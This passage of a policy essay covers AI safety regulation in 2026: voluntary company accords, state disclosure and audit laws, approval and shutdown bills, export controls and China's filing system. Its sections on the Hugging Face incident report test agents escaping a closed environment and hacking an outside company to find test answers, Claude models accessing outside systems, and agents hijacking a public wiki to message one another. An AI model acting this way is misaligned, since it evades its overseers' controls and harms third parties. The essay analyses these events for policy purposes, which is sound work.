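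| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | 12 September | mid-November | about 65 |
| Outside auditors under the accord | 29 September | 31 December (deadline) | 93 |
| Minimum internal standards under the accord | 29 September | 31 January 2027 (deadline) | 124 |

Comparing these measures with laws is slightly unfair, because nobody can enforce the measures. But they have taken effect, or soon will, in a year when rules still in Congress could not have. The rows also show that a company can stop its own work in a day, but needs weeks to bring in an existing evaluator and months to agree on a procedure with other companies or the government.

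### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic evidence on the 2023 promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on this measure.

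A company that scored zero may have protected its weights but kept its security measures private for good reasons. Neither the public nor a competitor deciding whether to keep its own promise can tell whether the weights were protected. An outside auditor could settle the question without revealing the details, but the accord's four layers send the auditor's findings to the company's own board and do not include publishing them.

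The record since then is mixed. Anthropic kept its promise of embedded access within five weeks, and OpenAI within about nine. But most of the trouble in 2026 arose during testing, which the 2023 promise to test models before release hardly addressed. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, as were the Claude models that gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Even conscientious testing could cause an incident. The signatories of the 2026 accord closed part of this gap by extending their promise to training.

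### Uneven take-up, and an antitrust suit

Only six companies signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer, although China's Moonshot AI released a model in July that came close to the best American ones on independent tests. Among the signatories, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay, but Lau and colleagues found that they announced no commitments like his.

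Voluntary restraint usually puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because their products are delayed while competitors can carry on and win customers. Restraint may still be worthwhile when the public is watching. The accord came after a series of incidents, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Public attention could fade, though, which would weaken the penalty for breaking a promise. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics argue that technology companies cannot reliably police themselves, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that binding audits and mandatory incident reports are among the leading proposals for the next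 Congress.

Companies that try to solve the problem by slowing down together may violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. About a week after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's merged company, which includes xAI), alleging that they had illegally coordinated the slowdown. At the beginning of October the case was still a proposed class action, so the four were not yet suing on behalf of all subscribers.

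The suit's outcome may depend largely on whether a public essay and a public reply amount to an agreement. The case against Google and SpaceXAI looks weaker, because their leaders praised the idea without promising anything. OpenAI still paused its own training a few days after the suit, and a company that slows down alone faces much less legal risk. The risk is greatest for a joint slowdown, which would best protect each company from losing customers to the others. A law requiring all of them to slow down could remove that risk, because the companies would be complying with a statute rather than making an agreement with one another.

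### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain began relying on voluntary testing before the United States introduced its June procedure, and it built a public institution to do the testing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, explains why it needed one. By 2022 the government had decided that existing authorities would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A bank regulator, for example, could examine how a bank used AI, but no authority was responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone used it.

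ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and in 2023 the British government created the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to monitor the risks of advanced models. That was quick by the standards of the previous section, but voluntary methods are not always fast. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed an international summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Britain did not host its AI Safety Summit until 2023, after ChatGPT had made the issue more urgent for governments.

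The institute tests leading developers' models before release, and companies take part by choice. Levi and colleagues judged in June 2026 that this gave the British government a more institutionalised role in testing than the American framework gave the US government. Britain did this without a statute. It has a standing body dedicated to testing, whereas the NSA, the White House and the Commerce Department were all involved in the American arrangements of 2026.

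The UK AI Security Institute's access to new models is less secure than its expertise. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". If the institute's testers see a model only after the American review, they have less time to warn British hospitals or power companies before the public gets it, and a developer in a hurry may release it without waiting for their tests.

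The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They recommended a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. With such a regulator, Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there, and a company that received the same request from Washington would have to weigh it against a legal duty.

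## Laws that require disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage their models' risks. Unlike the promises companies made at the White House, these requirements are enforced with fines, but each company still decides when to release a model.

### Who has to disclose what

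The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are companies above its thresholds for training compute and annual revenue. Each must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, that covers catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must explain, for example, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it handles models that only its own staff use.

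By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

Frontier developers must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days. This duty also applies to those below the revenue limit, but SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers.

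A 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of it resembles SB 53, but it adds a yearly outside audit and a simple form of registration. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the law. Unlike a licensing system, the law gives the state no grounds for rejecting a properly completed statement.

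In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act's words, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

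| Law | Strictest duties apply to | Deadline for reporting an incident | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
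| Illinois's act | Same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10²⁵ operations | 5 or 15 days under the Code | No, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, while a European fine of 3% would be $600 million. A company that broke several rules at once could face a larger American total, but it would have to break hundreds to match the European fine.

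### How a published plan becomes a legal standard

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company's framework says that outside biologists will test every new model for its ability to help make weapons. If the company releases a model they have not tested, it has broken the law, even though the law itself does not require that test. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

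Under this arrangement, lawmakers don't have to choose the right tests for a technology that may have changed by the time the law takes effect. But each company sets its own standard. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so lawyers at a cautious company might well advise it to promise as little as possible. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

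Incident reports are meant to reveal problems that safety plans could not predict. In California, a report must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will learn about them mainly from an anonymised yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027.

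Employees are another source of information. The California and Illinois laws add protection from retaliation for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. The EU has opened an anonymous inbox for people who work with a model's developer, and investigators can ask follow-up questions without learning who wrote. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), contractors can use it too.

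An audit tests whether a company follows its framework. In Illinois the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The White House accord requires less, because its auditors report only to the company's board.

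However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits compare companies with their own standards. A developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass, while one with an ambitious framework could fail on a detail. Readers would need to look at the framework as well as the audit result, which few members of the public will do.

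### The shortage of auditors

Requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents can work as soon as a law takes effect. Most of the large developers already had safety frameworks before California required them, and a state agency can receive reports with little more than a secure inbox and a few people to read them. Audits take longer to start because they need specialists who understand frontier models and are independent of the company, as well as some agreement on how to conduct the audits.

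An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the final law requires none. Illinois gave companies and auditors 18 months from the governor's signature to prepare. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one, which would also give the auditors some practice.

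On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of qualified auditors. The first, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation can qualify as an official verifier of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. Verifiers may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

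Developers do not have to hire one of these verifiers, but SB 813 gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can take into account that the system passed an audit to a recognised standard, although the audit does not settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405, will create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell audits covered by the law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have opened the register two years sooner and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could soften their criticism of a company and join it soon after the audit ends.

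The two states' dates do not fit together well, because Illinois's first audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due and a year before the register has to open. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to work out many of the methods themselves, probably together with the companies that pay them. The laws could still help later auditors. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described California's pair of laws as only the first step toward infrastructure for future audit requirements.

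Money may be as much of a problem as expertise. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Few non-profit groups could afford such an investigation without the company's help. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. If related models share a blind spot, the one doing the checking might miss what the other got wrong.

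### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to a closed environment. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Hardwareluxx's German news report *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

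The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems.

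It is less clear whether any law required OpenAI to tell anyone. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that it probably did not apply. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
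2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in July, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena think it might, partly because the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not deception. But the agents may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything from OpenAI. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

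The first and third categories seem to be narrower than SB 53's sponsors had planned. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Without that change, losing control of a model might have required a report even if no harm followed. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so from January 2027 the same incident could go unreported in all three states.

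European law does not depend on deaths or injuries in the same way, but it did not clearly cover the incident either. The AI Act's duties on the most advanced models begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. Punto Informatico's Italian report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who read the Act more broadly. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and the question may end up in court.

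OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about a different episode. In the spring, its agents took over a German website that anyone could edit and used it to exchange messages with one another, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. The Commission confirmed that it had received the report but did not confirm when. TNW could not establish which obligation OpenAI was following, since nobody had demonstrated measurable harm.

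So the EU heard about more incidents than the American states were entitled to hear about, but the text of the AI Act explains only part of the difference. The Code of Practice requires companies to report a cybersecurity breach even if it causes no casualties. OpenAI had signed the Code and already had contacts at the AI Office, which would gain the power to fine it on 2 August. A company in that position has good reason to report a doubtful case. It would have had much less to gain from telling a California agency about an incident outside the definition.

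The deadlines would also have mattered if the incident had been reportable under all of these rules. If OpenAI had discovered its models' role on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the incident, reports would have been due on 19 July in New York and Illinois, on 21 July under the EU's Code, and on 31 July in California. Another company with the same weakness as Hugging Face could have used the 12 days between the first and last deadlines to fix it.

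The law was simpler for Hugging Face, the victim. The law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a company must report a data breach to the authorities in the same way whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Legal responsibility for the agent's actions is harder to establish.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much of what outsiders know about the incident. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research to examine what happened, and published a 38-page technical report on 26 August (OpenAI 2026). A state incident form calls for "a short and plain statement". Arnold and Llerena list some things officials would want to know but could not learn from such a form, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A less cooperative company could have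 left all these questions unanswered.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI denied this. The dispute involved wording in OpenAI's own safety framework, which the company called ambiguous and had tried to clarify in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026). California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

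The case shows the problem with companies writing their own standards. OpenAI drafted the framework, and when accused of violating a passage, it could argue that the passage was unclear. A court might not accept its interpretation, but a prosecutor would first have to prove what the company had promised, and then that it had broken the promise. An outside auditor who read the framework every year might have found the ambiguity before the release.

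New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027, and Illinois companies need no framework until 2028.

Although the European AI Office prefers informal talks, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned model security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

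In October, Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. The Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient, Hardwareluxx reported, citing Euronews. By mid-October, it had not found a violation or imposed a penalty. If the companies' answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

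Members of the public can do little to start such a case, because the EU's general complaints form does not cover the duties of model developers. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain about the developer through a separate channel, and an insider can use the whistleblower inbox. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with EU data protection law. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

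### What disclosure can and cannot prevent

Critics can reasonably object that disclosure does not prevent harm. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and nothing in it would have stopped the test. A company could publish an honest assessment that its new model is dangerous, release the model anyway, and still comply fully with the disclosure rules. California's legislators admitted part of this in the law, writing that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

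If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain danger level without particular safeguards, SB 53 makes that commitment legally binding. But the company can set that level higher than it expects its models to reach, and the maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with what a delayed launch might cost.

The stronger argument for disclosure laws is that they help prepare for stricter rules. A regulator that decides whether a model may be released has to define dangerous capabilities, know how often safeguards fail, and employ people who have already examined AI companies from the inside. Published frameworks give it definitions to compare, incident reports give it a record of failures, and audits give some people the experience it needs to hire. If Illinois's auditors begin work in 2028 and Congress passes a licensing law in 2029, part of the time needed to build a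 licensing system will already have passed.

But that defence assumes that the right information reaches the people who write the stricter rules, and the state laws are weak on this. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, and to report more about models they use only internally. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to adjust the definitions. Some state laws limit how far officials can share what companies tell them about internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the federal government would probably lead the response to a national security threat.

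Wider duties would have drawbacks too. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to assess risks less carefully. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports of less serious incidents. For most incidents they would accept a brief notice first and details later, so that engineers can deal with the problem before they write about it. This seems a sensible compromise, although a brief notice would not have told Hugging Face's competitors how to protect themselves.

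Widening the definition of an incident would take a short amendment and no new institution. California's law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not to the definition of an incident. Illinois officials may suggest updates to any part of their law, but their first report is not due until January 2029.

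## Approval before release and the power to stop a model

Under the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, the company still decides whether to release a model. A government can take over that decision in two ways. An approval rule makes it unlawful to release a model until an authority has approved it. Stopping power lets a company release a model without approval, but allows the authority to suspend it later. The European Union has had a form of stopping power since August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to ask a developer to withdraw a model.

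The choice between requiring approval before release and relying on the power to stop a model matters most when officials cannot tell whether the model is dangerous, because only an approval requirement would then keep it off the market.

### Approval, from submission to decision

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, shows how approval could work. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer of a covered model would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model before release, and information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that would help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally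 have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. A substantially modified model would need a new review.

Each step can go wrong. The legal definition may leave out a small model with a dangerous ability. Companies also keep adjusting a model after its main training, so the version on sale may differ from the one the agency tested. The bill would reopen the review after a substantial change, but the developer would usually be the first to judge whether a change qualified. The tests may also miss abilities that users discover later, because a few examiners have only weeks to look for them, while a released model may have millions of users.

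Officials must then use the test results to approve or refuse each model. Suppose companies submit 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. In an average year, officials would stop 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of their refusals would be mistakes. About once every five years, they would approve a dangerous model. A stricter pass mark would let fewer dangerous models through but block more safe ones, and only better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake.

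A regulator could become too cautious because everyone would know who approved a model that helped somebody attack a power grid, but hardly anyone would see the benefits of a model that was wrongly refused. In Washington in 2026, however, much of the pressure was toward less caution. The White House called off the signing of its order on voluntary reviews in May because it feared hindering innovation, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

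The Gottheimer bill also allows release if the government fails to finish its review in time. Under American drug law, by contrast, a company may not sell a new drug just because the Food and Drug Administration is late. With automatic release, a shortage of staff weakens the rule. Suppose ten developers each submit one new model and two substantial modifications a year, and every review takes the full 60 days. A team that reviews one submission at a time could finish six a year, so the NSA would need five teams. If it had three, 12 of the 30 submissions could be released without a completed review.

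### Stopping power, from warning to order

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead rely on the power to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write within 90 days of the law's passage. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

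The biggest weakness of this procedure is delay. Somebody has to notice the problem, the company has up to 15 days to report it, and officials then consult one another before they act. In the Hugging Face case, 12 days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible, and a cyberattack can do all its damage in less time.

The bill's definitions would also leave gaps. It covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so unless officials treated it as a continuation of an older system, the bill would not cover it in its first months, when people know least about its dangers. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Both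 exclusions would probably have applied to the Hugging Face attack, the incident that prompted the bill.

A company may also be unable to carry out an order to stop a model. If it has published the model's weights, other people have copies, and suspending its own service changes little. For such open models, only a rule that applies before release can prevent misuse. A company can switch off a model that runs in its own data centres, but then every customer loses it, including hospitals and software firms that have built their work around it. Officials will probably hesitate longer to order a shutdown when more people depend on the model.

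The power to stop a model has a large advantage over approval before release because safe models reach the public without delay. Officials can also judge a model by what it has done, rather than relying entirely on predictions from tests.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped two models without a law written for that purpose. Researchers had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The Commerce Department responded with an "is-informed" letter requiring Anthropic to obtain export licences for both models. Anthropic withdrew them on 12 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

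Export rules normally list the goods that need a licence, and exporters check their products against the list. An is-informed letter tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence, so the government can act without first publishing a rule. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models altogether because it had customers abroad and would have found it hard to check the nationality of every user in the United States. Mills describes the letter as the first direct use of export controls on AI model weights. The Biden administration had written such a control in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

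The letter took two of the world's most capable models out of use almost at once and showed that a leading developer would obey. None of the bills in Congress could have done either that month. If the weakness in the safeguards was serious, criminals had 18 fewer days to exploit it.

However, export controls are poorly suited to the danger. They apply only to foreigners, but an American criminal can get around a model's safeguards as easily as a foreign one can. A developer that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept selling to Americans while the controls were in force. The controls also did not stop American employees from using the models inside the company, where the models could have continued to speed up AI research.

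Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, and a similar one on OpenAI, after informal negotiations. Another drawback is that such negotiations produce no general standard for the next developer to follow. A company that wants to contest a decision has few options, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

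The letter was defensible as an emergency measure, but it would be a poor permanent system because developers could not know in advance which models the government would stop or what a developer would have to do to get the stop lifted.

### The proposals of late 2026

The idea of an American approval law predates these events. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to bar advanced AI systems from sale until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). A year later, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By 4 December 2026 Congress had three broader proposals.

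Three US proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but Obernolte has not joined the revised version.

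The table also includes the two narrower bills and a draft called AEGIS, which Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Instrument | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before use, plus stopping power | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or for emergency orders a "serious and immediate danger" |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The model has no approval |
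| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and audits, plus stopping power | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | Approval, with release if the review is late | NSA, through its recommendations | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stopping power | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident |
| AEGIS draft | Stopping power through a court | A judge | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

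Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three broad proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The draft would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

MONITOR and FRONTIER leave the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. MONITOR would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, similarly calls the White House procedure a "de facto" licensing system. That procedure is unpublished, and a statute would at least make it public.

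FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. Its July version sorted developers into tiers, with the heaviest duties on the largest. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, all frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Large developers would also need certification that they had followed their chosen framework, and only very large ones would have a licensed organisation judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The bill tracker PolicyRisk puts the revenue thresholds at $50 million and $5 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that could reach $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's law.

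The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders under FRONTIER would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which approval before release does not, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. But the July bill applies only to an imminent "catastrophic risk", which PolicyRisk summarises as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that teaches an amateur to make a biological weapon is dangerous from the day of its release, but the attack might come a year later, and the company's lawyers would surely argue that the danger is not imminent. The wording that SAFE's sponsors use, "serious and immediate danger", has no minimum number of casualties but raises the same question about time.

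*Politico* published a leaked copy of Anthropic's AEGIS draft on 16 October. The draft would require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. The June letter supports him on speed, because the Commerce Department could act then without asking a court.

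There are still good reasons to involve a judge. An official who can remove a company's main product overnight could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor, and the events in June showed how little a company can do about it. It would be better to let the Commerce Secretary act first and require a court to review the order within a few days, so that the danger ends quickly and an unjustified order doesn't last long.

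Anthropic's position soon became stricter. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a legislative outline that includes independent safety testing and government power to block models that fail, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Why SAFE's emergency power would start first

The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

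This is probably because the two parts need very different preparation. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary needs legal authority, evidence about one model and a company to send the order to. Routine testing needs safety standards, evaluators with the right skills and security clearances, secure access to each company's systems, and rules about what happens when a model fails. Federal rules of this kind often take years, so 18 months is ambitious.

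The Secretary would gain the power to stop any dangerous model 18 months before having evaluators inside the companies to find out which models are dangerous. Until then, the evidence would have to come from voluntary testing, journalists, whistleblowers, or state incident reports, and those state reports would probably not have covered even the Hugging Face attack.

Congress could shorten this period by requiring companies to admit government evaluators within about three months and leaving the binding safety standards for later. Anthropic admitted METR's staff 33 days after promising to do so, without waiting for common test standards. The government evaluators would gather evidence for emergency orders while they helped write the standards.

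The 18 months have not started, because the draft is not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If the President vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators if 56 Democrats voted for it. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029.

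California may act sooner. In November, advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to prepare verified ways of shutting their models down. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California can move before Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree.

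### China's approval system

China has required something close to approval since 2023. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI that April, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Going from draft to taking effect took four months, compared with 51 months for the EU's first duties on general-purpose models.

In China, the rules apply to AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the authorities. The official word is "filing", but it works much like approval because a service may not open to the public until the process is complete.

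A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what companies must test. Its list of 31 kinds of risk starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit is sensible because it helps stop a model from passing by refusing almost everything.

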